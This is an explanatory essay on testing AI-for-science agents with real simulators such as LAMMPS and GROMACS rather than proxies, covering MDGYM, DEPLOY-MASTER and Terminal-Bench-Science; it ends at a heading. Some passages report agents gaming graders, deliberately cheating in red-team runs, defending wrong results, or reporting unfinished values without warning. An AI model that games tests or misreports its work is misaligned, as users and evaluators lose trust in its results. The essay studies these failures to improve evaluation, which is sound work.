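# Testing AI-for-science systems on real scientific software rather than on simplified proxies

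## What is being tested, and what counts as a proxy

An AI-for-science system is an AI model, or an agent built on one, that does part of a scientist's work. Some of these systems are predictive models, which take an input, such as a protein's sequence, and return a number or a structure, such as the protein's shape. Others are agents, language models that act in steps, running commands and reading the results, so they can operate programs that a scientist would otherwise operate. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, a survey by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), places both kinds on a scale of autonomy. The lowest level is the "computational oracle", a trained function that only answers the question a human puts to it. Agents that carry out set stages of a project are next, followed by agents that run the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis.

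Testing a predictive model is fairly simple in principle, since one can compare its outputs with known answers it never saw in training. Agents are harder to test, because much of what matters is how they handle scientific tools, the programs researchers use to compute or analyse. Test builders must decide how much of the real tool to include. The disputed claim is that developers should test AI-for-science systems against real scientific tools rather than simplified proxies, because this better shows practical, end-to-end usefulness. *DEPLOY-MASTER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on packaging scientific software automatically, states the claim in nearly those words. A proxy is an easier test or score that stands in for the performance one cares about. An end-to-end task runs from the stated problem to the final result and leaves every step to the agent.

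Many of these tools are simulators. LAMMPS, according to its manual, integrates Newton's equations of motion for anywhere from a handful to billions of interacting particles. GROMACS uses the same method, molecular dynamics, but its developers built it mainly for proteins, lipids and nucleic acids, while LAMMPS is better suited to metals, polymers and other materials. The user supplies starting positions for the atoms and a force field, a formula that gives the force on each atom from the positions of the others. The program computes the forces, moves every atom forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats this millions of times. The output is a trajectory, a record of where every atom went.

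VASP, the Vienna Ab initio Simulation Package, works at a more basic level and does not need a ready-made force field. According to the University of Vienna's *VASP* page, it computes an approximate solution to the many-body Schrödinger equation, which governs electrons in matter. One method it can use is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of the energy and structure of molecules and materials. GROMACS is free software, but VASP is proprietary and requires a licence, which makes it awkward to include in a public test. In June 2026, VASP's developers published guidelines for using AI coding assistants without exposing the code.

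### One quantity, six tests

Dissolve table salt in water and the sodium and chloride ions wander about as water molecules knock into them. The diffusion coefficient, D, measures how fast they spread. To get it from a simulation one uses the Einstein relation, which for long times t is

D = ⟨|r(t) − r(0)|²⟩ / 6t

where r(t) is an ion's position at time t and the angle brackets mean an average over many ions and starting moments. In practice one plots this mean square displacement against time, fits a straight line and divides the slope by six. *Electrochemistry, Ion Adsorption and Dynamics in the Double Layer* (2021) contains an ordinary example: 148 ions and 4,000 water molecules at 298 kelvin, simulated for ten nanoseconds, gave 0.94 ± 0.07 for sodium and 1.26 ± 0.08 for chloride, in units of 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. (All the diffusion coefficients below are in that unit.) At one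 femtosecond per step, ten nanoseconds is ten million steps.

There are at least six ways to test whether an AI system can find such a number, and they differ in how much of the real work they keep.

The proxy that takes the least effort is a knowledge question. A tester might ask which part of the curve to fit the line to, and offer four options. The right answer is the straight part, since according to the documentation for *gmx msd*, GROMACS's diffusion tool, the result is accurate only where the curve is completely linear. The question tests whether the system can recognise this fact, but not whether it would think to look at the curve without being prompted.

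A mocked tool returns canned or invented output instead of running the real program. For example, when an agent asks it to simulate a one-molar salt solution at 298 kelvin, it returns 0.94 regardless of the force field, time step or run length requested. The test can show whether the agent picks a sensible tool, fills in the arguments and reads the reply correctly, but it cannot detect a bad simulation setup because the setup does not affect the output. Similar compromises are common outside science. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. It classed shopping tasks on a mock website as only partly real.

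In a toy simulator the output does depend on what the agent does, though by much simpler rules than in the real tool. Suppose the "ions" hop at random between neighbouring points of a cubic grid, a distance a apart, once every interval τ. The agent still has to run the program, collect displacements and fit the line. It meets no electric charges, no water and no fussy input files. The tester, for their part, gets an exact answer for free, since for this walk D = a²/6τ. Real salt water offers no such formula. (The simplicity of the program and the simplicity of the thing simulated are separate matters. Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *MDGYM*, a benchmark of molecular simulations, include a diffusion problem about a two-dimensional fluid of idealised particles, which the agent must solve with real software.)

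Precomputation keeps the real physics without making each agent wait for a simulation. The tester runs the ten-nanosecond simulation once, saves the trajectory and gives the same file to every agent. The agent still has to choose which stretch of the curve to fit, handle units correctly and estimate an error. Choosing the stretch takes some care, because the GROMACS tool fits from 10% to 90% of the curve by default and returns a number whether or not that stretch is straight. The test no longer covers any of the earlier work, which includes building the box of salt water, choosing a force field, recovering from a crash and deciding whether ten nanoseconds is long enough.

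In a full run the agent does all of that itself. An executed benchmark is a set of tasks in which the real software runs during the test. For the diffusion problem, the agent must place ions and water in a box, assign the forces, relax any atoms that sit too close together, let temperature and density settle, run the production stretch and then analyze the results. Some mistakes stop the program with an error message, but the more interesting ones let it finish. For example, a simulation runs to completion whether the sodium and chloride ions have their full charges of ±1 or scaled charges of ±0.75. In *Scaled charges for ions* (2025), simulations with full charges greatly underestimated how fast water diffuses in salt solution, while those with charges of ±0.75 agreed best with experiment.

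The size of the box also affects the result, because simulators usually surround the box with copies of itself, which slows diffusion when the box is small. The review *Diffusivity of CO2 in H2O* gives the usual correction, which adds ξk_BT/6πηL to the simulated value, where ξ is about 2.84, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity and L the width of the box. For a box five nanometres wide and a liquid as viscous as water, the correction is roughly 0.14, or about 15% of the sodium figure above. A task that doesn't specify whether to apply it therefore has two defensible answers.

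Even a full simulation run does not involve real salt water. The most demanding test is a physical experiment, in which the agent either directs laboratory equipment or predicts a number that somebody then measures. Kumar and colleagues mention one benchmark of the first kind, AILA, whose agents operate an atomic force microscope. For the second kind, a measurement for sodium might follow a labelled isotope as it spreads. *Insights into Ionic Diffusion in C-S-H Gel Pore from Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2025) gives a simulated value of 1.07 for a two-molar solution, close to the tracer measurement of 1.175. The agreement is worse for chloride in a dilute solution in *Development of an insilico model of eccrine sweat using molecular modelling techniques*, where the simulated value is 1.55 and the measured value is 2.03.

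The gap can be much larger. *Implementation and Validation of an OpenMM Plugin for the Deep Potential Representation* reports the diffusion of pure water computed with the same machine-learned force field in LAMMPS and another simulator, OpenMM. Before any correction for box size, the results were 0.530 and 0.542, while the measured value is 2.296. The comparison was meant to test the new plugin, and the close agreement was good evidence that it worked. But an agent that reported 0.530 would pass a test based on the OpenMM run even though its value for water was too low by a factor of more than four. Comparing results with experiment catches this sort of error, but a single measured number is not enough to tell whether the force field, the setup or the analysis was at fault.

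### From a submission to a score

Suppose the agent runs its simulation and submits 0.90 for sodium. To score this, the tester needs a reference value to compare it with, usually from an expert's own run, and a tolerance, which is how far a submission may be from the reference and still pass. A tolerance of zero would fail correct submissions, because two correct simulations with different random starting velocities will not agree exactly.

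Kumar and colleagues accept a number if it is within 5% or 2.77 standard errors of the reference, whichever is larger. The 2.77 is 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval, times √2, because the agent's run and the expert's run each have their own random error. If the ±0.07 above is a standard error, sodium values between about 0.75 and 1.13 pass, and an agent that reported the chloride figure, 1.26, by mistake would fail.

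How well this works depends on the quality of the reference run. *Nonlinear conductivity of aqueous electrolytes* (2024) includes a GROMACS simulation with only six pairs of ions in 32,761 water molecules. With so few ions to average over, the sodium value was still uncertain after 40 nanoseconds, at 1.28 ± 0.34. If a tester used this run as the reference, the same rule would pass any sodium value from about 0.35 to 2.21, so it would accept the run's chloride value, 2.05, as a correct answer for sodium.

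The grader is the program, person or language model that decides whether a submission passes. A few lines of code can grade a single number. Agents also submit text, files and code, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes graders for these that match strings, run tests on submitted code or use another model to judge the submission.

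Testing an agent also involves a harness and a container. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a loop to act in. Claude Code and Codex are examples, and some papers call it a framework or scaffold. A container is a packaged software environment that runs the same way on different machines, so every agent uses the same version of GROMACS and the same libraries. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses a fairly careful setup in which each task has its own container and a separate grader computes the score on data the agent never sees.

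### Validity

A score is useful only as evidence for a claim, and validity means that the score supports the claim people make from it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, argue that judging a test therefore requires looking at the claim. In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), four of the same researchers reduce this to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

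A mismatch can arise because the test is wrong or because it is only narrow, and the two need different fixes. A wrong test scores answers incorrectly even on the task it sets. Zhu and colleagues found an example in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service work such as changing airline tickets. Some of its tasks are impossible by design, and the grader counted an empty reply to these as a success. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than one built on GPT-4o. In the diffusion example, if the tester had fitted the reference value to a curved stretch of the plot, or had written the answer key in different units from the question, the test would be wrong and its scores would support no claim until someone fixed it.

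A narrow test correctly measures a small part of the job. The question about where to fit the line is sound, and a system that answers it correctly does know where to fit the line. The mistake is to conclude from this that the system can measure diffusion. An evaluator can either limit the claim to what was tested or gather evidence that the narrow score predicts the broader ability. Repeating the test does not help because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still cover too little of its target.

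A realistic test is less narrow than a proxy, but it can still be wrong. If a test requires a full GROMACS run but compares the result with an incorrect reference value, it will fail good agents. A multiple-choice quiz can be free of errors, and realistic tests may even be more prone to them because they have more parts that can break.

Whether something counts as a proxy also depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent can compute a diffusion coefficient with GROMACS, a full run tests it directly, and the simpler tests are proxies for that run. If the claim is that the agent can find out how fast sodium moves through water, the full run is also a proxy, and the accuracy of the force field limits how good a proxy it is.

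People who build and use these tests can take four positions. The first is that agents should run the real software, because otherwise their mistakes don't have the consequences they would have in research. The second is that simplified tests are enough, because their scores predict real performance well enough and the money saved buys more tasks and repeats. The third is that the expensive parts should be computed in advance, so that agents work on genuine output and nobody has to pay to rerun the same simulation. The fourth is that only measurements of nature should be accepted, because even a flawless run of a simulator can give the wrong answer about the world.

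## The case for running the real software, seen in molecular simulation

Some bad settings let a simulation finish without an error message but produce a believable number that is wrong, as full charges on the salt ions did. So, the argument goes, testing whether an agent can do the work requires letting it run the software and comparing its output with a trusted value, not just asking it what it would do or checking that the program ran.

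### Runs that finish and are still wrong

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort agents' mistakes by how much harm they do and how easy they are to notice. Their simplest example is a simulation whose instructions call for a time step of 2 femtoseconds. An agent that uses 1 femtosecond wastes computing time but still gets a valid result, which they call a benign error. At 10 femtoseconds the simulation crashes, which is a loud error. At 3 femtoseconds it finishes but the thermodynamics are wrong, which is a silent error.

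A rough calculation puts a 3-femtosecond step just inside the limit of stability. The fastest motion in many molecular systems is the stretching of bonds to hydrogen, at roughly 3,500 cm⁻¹, or one vibration every 9.5 femtoseconds. For an ideal spring, the usual integration method (velocity Verlet) stays stable as long as the step is shorter than the period divided by π, here about 3.03 femtoseconds. With a 3-femtosecond step, the atoms therefore don't fly apart, but the computed motion is badly distorted. A 10-femtosecond step is longer than an entire vibration.

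A single wrong option can also do it. Park and colleagues had an agent write LAMMPS scripts to record the mean square displacement of lithium ions in a battery electrolyte, the same quantity as in the salt-water example. All 100 scripts had correct syntax, and 99 of them were wrong. The instructions said to remove any drift of the whole system, and the agent responded by switching on an option named "com", for centre of mass. That option subtracts the centre of mass of the selected atoms, in this case the lithium ions alone, so it removes part of the motion that the script is supposed to measure. If N ions move independently, the result is

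D(reported) = (1 − 1/N) × D(true)

which is 10% too low for ten ions and about 3% too low for thirty. Nobody would spot either from the output. The agent ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini, and it could already search the LAMMPS documentation. When a larger model marked the relevant passages for it, 66% of the scripts passed.

In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) counted scripts that ran separately from scripts that were right. They asked eight language models for ten LAMMPS scripts on each of three tasks: letting an aluminium crystal settle at room temperature, heating nickel until it melts, and firing a niobium projectile at a niobium target at two kilometres per second. They put each script through a syntax checker, ran it for ten time steps, and compared its settings with a checklist of physical requirements.

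| Task | Passed syntax check (of 80) | Ran as written | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at rest | 76 | 61 | 58 |
| Nickel heated to melting | 69 | 26 | 23 |
| Niobium impact | 48 | 11 | 1 |

On the first two tasks, nearly every script that ran was also correct, so counting completed runs would have been a decent proxy. On the impact task, it would have been almost useless. Two more impact scripts ran after the testers swapped in a blank force field, but neither was correct. These figures are less firm than they look because ten steps is a very short run, and scripts from the three newest models were graded with an automatic checklist, with no expert confirming the results.

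Holbrook and colleagues then let two models use the syntax checker and the ten-step run while writing scripts. Five of six scripts were fully correct. The sixth passed every automatic check, but its simulation box was 3.3 times the intended length in each direction, or about 36 times the intended volume, because the script multiplied by the crystal's lattice spacing once too often. Holbrook and colleagues say a person would have had to find this error by examining the thermodynamic output or a picture of the system.

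The problem also occurs outside molecular dynamics. In *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent failed to raise the bond dimension, a setting that limits how much entanglement a simulated quantum state can hold, from 1, which allows none. The outputs looked complete, and only a close look at the data showed that they were unreliable. Asking the agent to check its own work may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), on simulations that couple several kinds of physics, describes agents that defended a wrong result with sophisticated, internally consistent arguments and, when prompted further, elaborated those arguments without correcting the physics.

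People make such mistakes too. In *Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations*, Merz and Shirts (2018) list cases where unphysical settings changed the kinds of results that papers report, including protein folding, lipid membrane behavior and the properties of liquids. They propose tests that users can run on their own output, now available in the Python package *physical_validation*. One test checks whether the atoms' kinetic energies follow the distribution implied by the temperature.

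These tests need no reference value, which counts somewhat against the claim that agents' output must be compared with one. A test of the integrator's precision might well catch the 3-femtosecond step. It would not catch the oversized niobium box, where the agent simulated the wrong object, or the "com" option, where it measured the wrong motion, because the simulated physics can be sound in both cases. Those errors can only be detected by knowing what the task required.

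A more serious difficulty is that a tester can find many silent errors by reading the script alone. Park and colleagues go further and say that this is the only way to find them. The best reply is that some decisions arise only once a simulation has produced data, as their own experiments show. They had a team of agents run the full lithium calculation 30 times. The written procedure was to extend the simulation if a straight line fitted the displacement curve poorly (R² below 0.97). In seven runs, R² was just below this threshold. The agents extended the simulation in three of these, reported the unfinished value with a warning in three, and reported it without a warning in one. A tester could not have predicted these choices by reading the original script.

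Four of the team's 30 full runs ended in silent errors and none in loud ones. A single GPT-5 agent with the same tools and instructions did worse, with twelve silent errors and one loud one. The sample is small and covers only one type of calculation, but a user would have missed almost all of the single agent's failures.

Comparing outputs with a reference also misses some errors. With thirty lithium ions, for example, the "com" mistake would pass a test with a 5% tolerance. Still, a full run scored against a reference catches many errors that leave no other trace in the output, and it is the only test that includes the decisions an agent must make along the way.

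### How MDGYM works

MDGYM is the most thorough attempt so far to build a test of this kind for molecular dynamics. Kumar and colleagues released it in May 2026 with 169 problems and revised it in December. The revised version has 200 problems (64 easy, 70 medium and 66 hard), which require 366 quantities in total. Each problem specifies either LAMMPS or GROMACS, and the agent gets a working installation of that program.

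In one problem, the agent simulates polyethylene, the plastic in shopping bags. It starts from a structure of 20 carbon and 40 hydrogen atoms and repeats it 17, 16 and 2 times along the three axes, which makes 32,640 atoms. It applies AIREBO, a force field for hydrocarbons, gives the atoms velocities corresponding to a temperature of 300 kelvin, and runs 1,000 steps of half a femtosecond each. It must then write the average potential energy per particle to a file as a bare number.

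The problem statement specifies nearly all of this, down to how often LAMMPS should update its list of neighbouring atoms, and the testers supply the force-field file. The agent therefore makes few scientific choices. The simulation also covers only half a picosecond, a twenty-thousandth of the ten-nanosecond salt-water run described earlier. MDGYM thus tests whether an agent can carry out a fairly detailed plan. Because the plan is supplied, failure counts more heavily against the agent, but success is weaker evidence that it could have drawn up the plan itself.

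The builders ran the simulations themselves to produce the reference values. They adapted many of the input files from examples in the LAMMPS and GROMACS repositories, tutorials or research papers, changing the material, the loading or the conditions. An agent that remembers the original example can therefore reuse much of the script but not the answer. Most of the reference simulations go through the same stages as the salt-water run, from relaxing the starting structure to the production stretch. Each reference value has an estimated error, which is used in setting the tolerance.

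Five human evaluators tested whether the problem statements include everything needed to get the right answer. They worked through problems with 95 target quantities and matched the reference value on all 95. If those quantities were a random sample, one could be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of the full set, or eleven of the 366, are impossible to reproduce. This suggests that the problems are solvable as written, though it doesn't show how often a typical researcher would succeed under the agents' time limit.

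The score for a problem is the fraction of required quantities that fall within tolerance:

s = (number of quantities that pass) / (number of quantities required)

Suppose a problem asks for the average temperature, the density and the radius of gyration of a polymer chain, which measures how spread out the chain is. An agent that gets only the first two right scores s = 2/3. Kumar and colleagues count a problem as solved only if s = 1, so this one counts as a failure in the success rate.

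The stricter measure is more informative because some quantities come out right almost automatically. A simulation's thermostat is an algorithm that holds the temperature at whatever value the user sets. If the agent sets 300 kelvin, the average temperature will be near 300 kelvin even with the wrong force field. In the May version, average temperature was by far the most common target, appearing in 87 of the 169 problems. Transport properties such as diffusion and viscosity, which depend much more on the details of the simulation, made up only 6 of 303 targets.

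Each problem also has its own time limit:

T = 300 seconds + 3 × (runtime of the reference simulation)

The time limit for each problem is 300 seconds for reading the problem and planning, plus three times the length of the reference run, which allows about three full attempts. The polyethylene problem has a limit of 3,450 seconds, which implies a reference run of (3,450 − 300)/3 = 1,050 seconds, or 17.5 minutes. For a reference run of 20 seconds, the limit would be 360 seconds, 300 of them fixed. When time runs out, the harness stops the agent and the problem counts as failed.

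### Knowing and doing

Kumar and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses each: GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source harness OpenHands, solved 85 of the 200 problems, including 69% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones. The model mattered far more than the harness. Qwen 3.8 27B, the weakest model, solved no more than 5% of the problems in any harness.

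Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The revised paper uses one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, to check results but does not test it as an agent. The scores therefore probably understate what current agents can do.

The scores are much higher than in May, when the best agents solved 21% of the easy problems and less than 10% of the harder ones. The increase can't all be attributed to better models, because the revised benchmark has different problems and a different scoring rule. The May version accepted only values within 5% of the reference, while the later rule allows more room where the reference value is noisy.

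On knowledge questions about the same problems, models scored 80 to 90%. The gap between these scores and their scores for running the software is 11 to 21 percentage points on easy problems, but 50 or 60 points on medium and hard ones. This is perhaps the paper's most useful result for defending tests on real software, because easier quiz topics can't explain the difference when both tests cover the same problems.

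The gap may mean that the models can state facts they cannot apply, as with the GPT-5-mini agent that had the LAMMPS documentation and still chose the wrong option. But some gap would appear even if agents applied their knowledge perfectly, because a simulation requires many correct decisions in a row. If an agent gets each decision right 90% of the time, independently, it gets ten in a row right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. (Ten is an illustration; nobody has counted the decisions in an MDGYM problem.) Park and colleagues saw a similar decline in their lithium calculation, where fewer runs survived at each successive stage. Real agents can also notice an error and go back, which reduces the effect.

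Both explanations probably contribute, but their relative importance hardly matters for choosing a test. Either way, the 85% quiz score would be more than fifty percentage points too high as a forecast of success on hard problems.

### Where the runs fail

The May version gives the clearest count of runs lost partway through. In LAMMPS, Codex got 58 simulations past the starting stage and 34 through the data-collecting stage, while Claude Code got 48 and 25. Losses were heavier in GROMACS, where Codex started 55 and finished 15, and Claude Code started 70 and finished 33. A mistake at any stage ruins everything after it, so an agent that sets up nine-tenths of a GROMACS simulation correctly may still get no usable result.

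Running to the end did not guarantee an answer or a correct one. On the easy problems in May, Codex attempted a simulation in 98% of cases, produced an answer in 37% and got it right in 21%. Success rates are higher in the revised version, which uses newer models, but Kumar and colleagues still find a drop at each of these steps for every agent.

A language model also sorted the engines' error messages into classes, by majority of three votes. In the May data, about three-quarters of the LAMMPS errors arose while the program was reading its input, before any atom had moved. Missing or mismatched force-field settings accounted for 17.6% of all LAMMPS errors. Another 13.6% were "lost atoms", which LAMMPS reports when atoms leave the region it is tracking, often because the starting arrangement was unstable. In GROMACS, the largest class (29.0%) was a mismatch between the file that lists the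 atoms' positions and the file that describes how they are bonded. Invalid run settings made up 23.2%, and faults within the bonding file 21.7%.

Kumar and colleagues read these results as a lack of "physical grounding". That seems too strong for some of the errors. An agent that writes two files with different numbers of atoms may have kept poor track of its system rather than misunderstood the physics. In the revised version, syntax errors are still the most common failure for all four models, occurring in 30% of the failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and 43% of those by GPT 5.5. A syntax checker or a ten-step run would expose many of these errors with a small fraction of the computation, so they are weak evidence that full runs are needed.

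The errors that do support full runs are those that produce no error message. Among failed attempts, 22% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GPT 5.5 were simulations that ran without an error but led to a wrong value. Over the three harnesses, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 223 of 600 attempts and failed 377, so about 83 of its failures were of this kind. A user who trusted every answer from an error-free run would therefore have accepted roughly 306 answers, of which 27% had at least one wrong quantity. The same calculation for GPT 5.5 gives 44%.

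Silent failures were rare for the weaker models, at about 6% of failures for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2% for Qwen 3.8 27B, because most of their attempts failed earlier. The silent share may well keep growing as models learn to write valid input files. Park and colleagues' single agent, which had expert instructions and software documentation, may show where this leads, since twelve of its thirteen failures were silent.

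Most of the silent failures in MDGYM came from the simulation rather than the analysis. The simulation was wrong in 18% of Claude Opus 4.8's failed attempts and the analysis in 3%. For GPT 5.5, the figures were 31% and 7%. Analysis mistakes can still be subtle. To find the temperature at which a polymer turns glassy, researchers plot density against temperature, fit one straight line to the cold end and another to the hot end, and take the point where the lines cross. Fitting the lines over different ranges moves that point, so the answer can be wrong even when the simulation is sound.

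Kumar and colleagues also tested analysis separately, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the correct simulation outputs and asking them only to extract the required quantities. Any error in this test must come from the analysis, so it measures analysis errors more cleanly than sorting failed attempts afterward does. Like any test that supplies precomputed outputs, it leaves out setting up and running the simulation, which account for most of the failures above. An agent could therefore do well on this test and still be unable to produce the outputs it was given.

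### Is it just the time limit?

With a time limit of three reference runs plus five minutes, an agent that needs four attempts, or that thinks for ten minutes before starting, may run out of time on a problem it could have solved in an afternoon. That would be a fault in the test, because few researchers work to such a short deadline.

Kumar and colleagues tested this objection by doubling the fixed allowance from 300 to 600 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 problems. The extra time did not eliminate the failures. This is some evidence against the objection, but it covers only one model, which is not among the two strongest. The extra time is also a much larger proportional increase for some problems than for others. When the reference run takes 20 seconds, the limit rises from 360 to 660 seconds. For the polyethylene problem, it would rise from 3,450 to 3,750 seconds, an increase of less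 than 9% that would cover less than a third of another full run.

The failure counts are consistent with the objection for Claude Opus 4.8. The named failure types together cover at most 67% of its failed attempts, so at least 33% fit none of them. These may include attempts that ran out of time, because Kumar and colleagues do not count a timed-out attempt as giving up early. For GPT 5.5, the share that fits none of the named types could be as low as 9%.

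Time pressure is a less likely explanation for the silent failures, since in those cases the agent finished and submitted an answer. It may still have contributed, because an agent short of time can choose a shorter simulation than the problem needs. When Park and colleagues' agents reported lithium values from simulations that should have run longer, the agent in charge cited the user's request for a "quick" simulation. Settling this would require giving the strongest models several times the full budget, including the part that scales with the reference run, and counting how many of the medium and hard problems they then solve.

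## How scientific software and research workflows are turned into tests

Kumar and colleagues built MDGYM around two well-known programs and existing examples. Testing agents across the sciences requires much more working software and many more tasks whose answers a grader can check. In 2026 one team installed tens of thousands of scientific programs in a single day, but good tasks have been far scarcer than software.

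### Getting the software to run

Scientific programs are often hard to install because they depend on particular compilers and libraries, and their instructions may be out of date. Wang and colleagues built DEPLOY-MASTER, a system that uses language models to find such programs, install them and check that they start.

The search began with a list of 91 scientific and engineering fields. A language model turned each field into keywords, which the system used to search the web and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. It then found more projects through connections such as shared contributors and the software each project relied on. In total, it found more than 500,000 repositories, which are collections of a project's code and documentation. Simple rules removed duplicates, tutorials and lists of links, leaving 240,645. An agent then judged that 52,550 of these contained a scientific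 tool that someone could run.

For each candidate, a model read the installation guides and any existing build files, searched the web if these were not enough, and wrote a build recipe, which is a list of commands that installs the program and its dependencies in a container. A second model checked the recipe against the repository, pointed out inconsistencies and proposed corrections. The two models repeated this exchange until the recipe stopped changing. The system then built the container and ran one minimal command to see whether the program worked.

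Of the 52,550 attempts made in one day, 50,112 (95.36%) succeeded. In early experiments, a single model working mainly from the documentation had succeeded only 50 to 60% of the time. The second model probably accounts for much of the improvement, but perhaps not all, because Wang and colleagues had also improved how the system scheduled jobs and allocated memory. They report no run in which the second model was the only change.

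Success rates were somewhat lower for programs in C, C++, Fortran and R, though still close to 90% or above. The small drop affects the kind of software this debate is mostly about, because heavy simulators such as LAMMPS and GROMACS are largely written in C++. Wang and colleagues also list two problems they have not solved: tools that need special hardware, and calculations that run across several machines at once. A pipeline that starts from open-source code also cannot supply a licensed program like VASP.

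The minimal command is a weak test. For GROMACS, a command that prints the version number would show that the program is installed and can find its libraries, but not that it can run a simulation, let alone get the right diffusion coefficient for salt water. A badly chosen compiler option can change a program's numerical results even if the program still starts. Running each program's own test suite would be a better check, but many repositories probably have none, since a substantial fraction lack even a standard build file.

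Wang and colleagues propose evaluation on real tools, but no agent in their paper attempts a scientific problem with any of the 50,112 tools, and they do not compare any real tool with a proxy. The 95.36% is a result about installation, though it weakens one practical objection to executed benchmarks, that setting up the software takes too much labour.

### From a scientist's problem to a graded task

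A working program becomes a test only when somebody supplies a problem and a way to mark the answer. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, collects such problems from working scientists. In a May 2026 call for tasks, its parent project, Terminal-Bench, required each task to come from real research, produce output that a program could check, and be too hard for the best current agents to solve reliably. The call excluded open-ended work such as generating hypotheses or reviewing the literature.

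Scientists proposed 920 tasks for Terminal-Bench, and reviewers approved 464 of them. Contributors built and submitted 386, and 70 were included in version 0.1, released in August 2026. The largest proportional drop came after submission, when fewer than one in five tasks got in. Some of the other 316 may have been unfinished rather than rejected, because submissions for version 0.2 were already open, with a deadline of 5 October. In total, 376 people helped propose, build and review tasks to produce these 70, whereas DEPLOY-MASTER set up about 70 programs every two minutes.

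*Terminal-Bench-Science*, a page by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, describes how proposed tasks are reviewed. A language model screens each proposal for feasibility. A reviewer and then a senior reviewer check that the task is realistic, that the instructions are clear and that the grader tests what the instructions require. After the contributor builds the task, automated checks examine its files, and then several kinds of agent try it. An "oracle" run, which normally means running the contributor's own solution, confirms that a correct answer passes. Leading agents attempt the task honestly, which shows whether it is too easy. Other agents are told to cheat, for example by hunting for the expected answer or by submitting something that satisfies the grader without doing the work. Experts in the field and in software make further checks before the task is added to the benchmark.

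The cheating runs are a good idea and would very likely have exposed the flaw in τ-bench that let an agent pass tasks by doing nothing. But if the contributor made the same scientific mistake in both the solution and the grader, the oracle run will still pass, and a better solution may fail. Only a reviewer who knows the field can catch that mistake.

The tasks are varied. One asks for code that generates three-dimensional shapes of molecules under given constraints, using the chemistry library RDKit. Another asks the agent to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written protocol. A third asks for a proof of an inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. All three involve running real software, but the lake task analyzes existing data and the proof uses no data. The overall score is therefore weaker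 evidence of how well an agent runs simulators than a score on MDGYM would be.

Because of how the tasks were selected, an agent that scores 30% has not shown that it can do 30% of a scientist's computing. Reviewers rejected tasks that leading agents already solved easily, which makes agents look worse than they would on a typical sample of computational research. They also rejected tasks that a program cannot check, which may well make agents look better, if judging an open-ended result is harder than producing a checkable one.

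### From 30% to 68%

Each model attempted each of the 70 tasks three times, for 210 attempts. An attempt succeeds only if it passes all of the task's tests. When the benchmark was released, the best agent was Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, which succeeded in 30.0% of attempts, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 22.4%. In an October 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard from Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%, with error bars of about three points. The full set of attempts cost nearly $5,000 for each of these two models. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were released only six weeks apart.

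GPT-6 Astra did best on the mathematical tasks, succeeding in 80% of attempts, compared with about 60% in the life sciences and 59% in the physical sciences. Without the mathematical tasks, its overall score would be 64%, so mathematics accounts for only a little of the rise.

The way reviewers chose the tasks may account for more. They calibrated version 0.1 against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest models at the time. If models A and B can each solve half of all proposed tasks, with no connection between the two halves, and reviewers keep only the tasks that A fails, A will score zero and B will score 50%. Real selection was much less strict, but it still puts the models used for calibration at a disadvantage compared with later models. A later release did not guarantee a high score, though, since Grok 4.7 came out in late September and solved only 14.3% of the tasks.

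Companies' own figures differ from the snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 64.6%, which is close to the snapshot's figure. *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure of 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the snapshot has 40%. That gap is larger than the stated errors can comfortably explain. The cause is unclear, though the two evaluations may have used different settings. Ranking models on a ten-point lead would be unwise when the testers differ, but both OpenAI's and Snorkel AI's figures show a rise from 30% to well over 60%.

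The benchmark's openness makes the rise harder to interpret. Contributors submit tasks to a public repository, and the Terminal-Bench team wants AI companies to optimise their models against the benchmark, hoping this will lead to better tools for scientists. Developers use it to track training. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), for instance, presents a model trained on research tasks written by physicists and includes Terminal-Bench-Science among its tests. Training on similar problems can produce broadly useful skill, or skill that does not extend much beyond the kind of task in the benchmark. A private set of comparable tasks would help distinguish the two.

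Terminal-Bench plans to calibrate each release against the best models of the day, dropping tasks that have become easy or turn out to be underspecified, so scores from different versions will not be directly comparable. If the best score falls from 68% on version 0.1 to 20% on version 0.2, that will not mean agents have got worse. Measuring progress will require running old and new models on the same version.

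### What other benchmarks run

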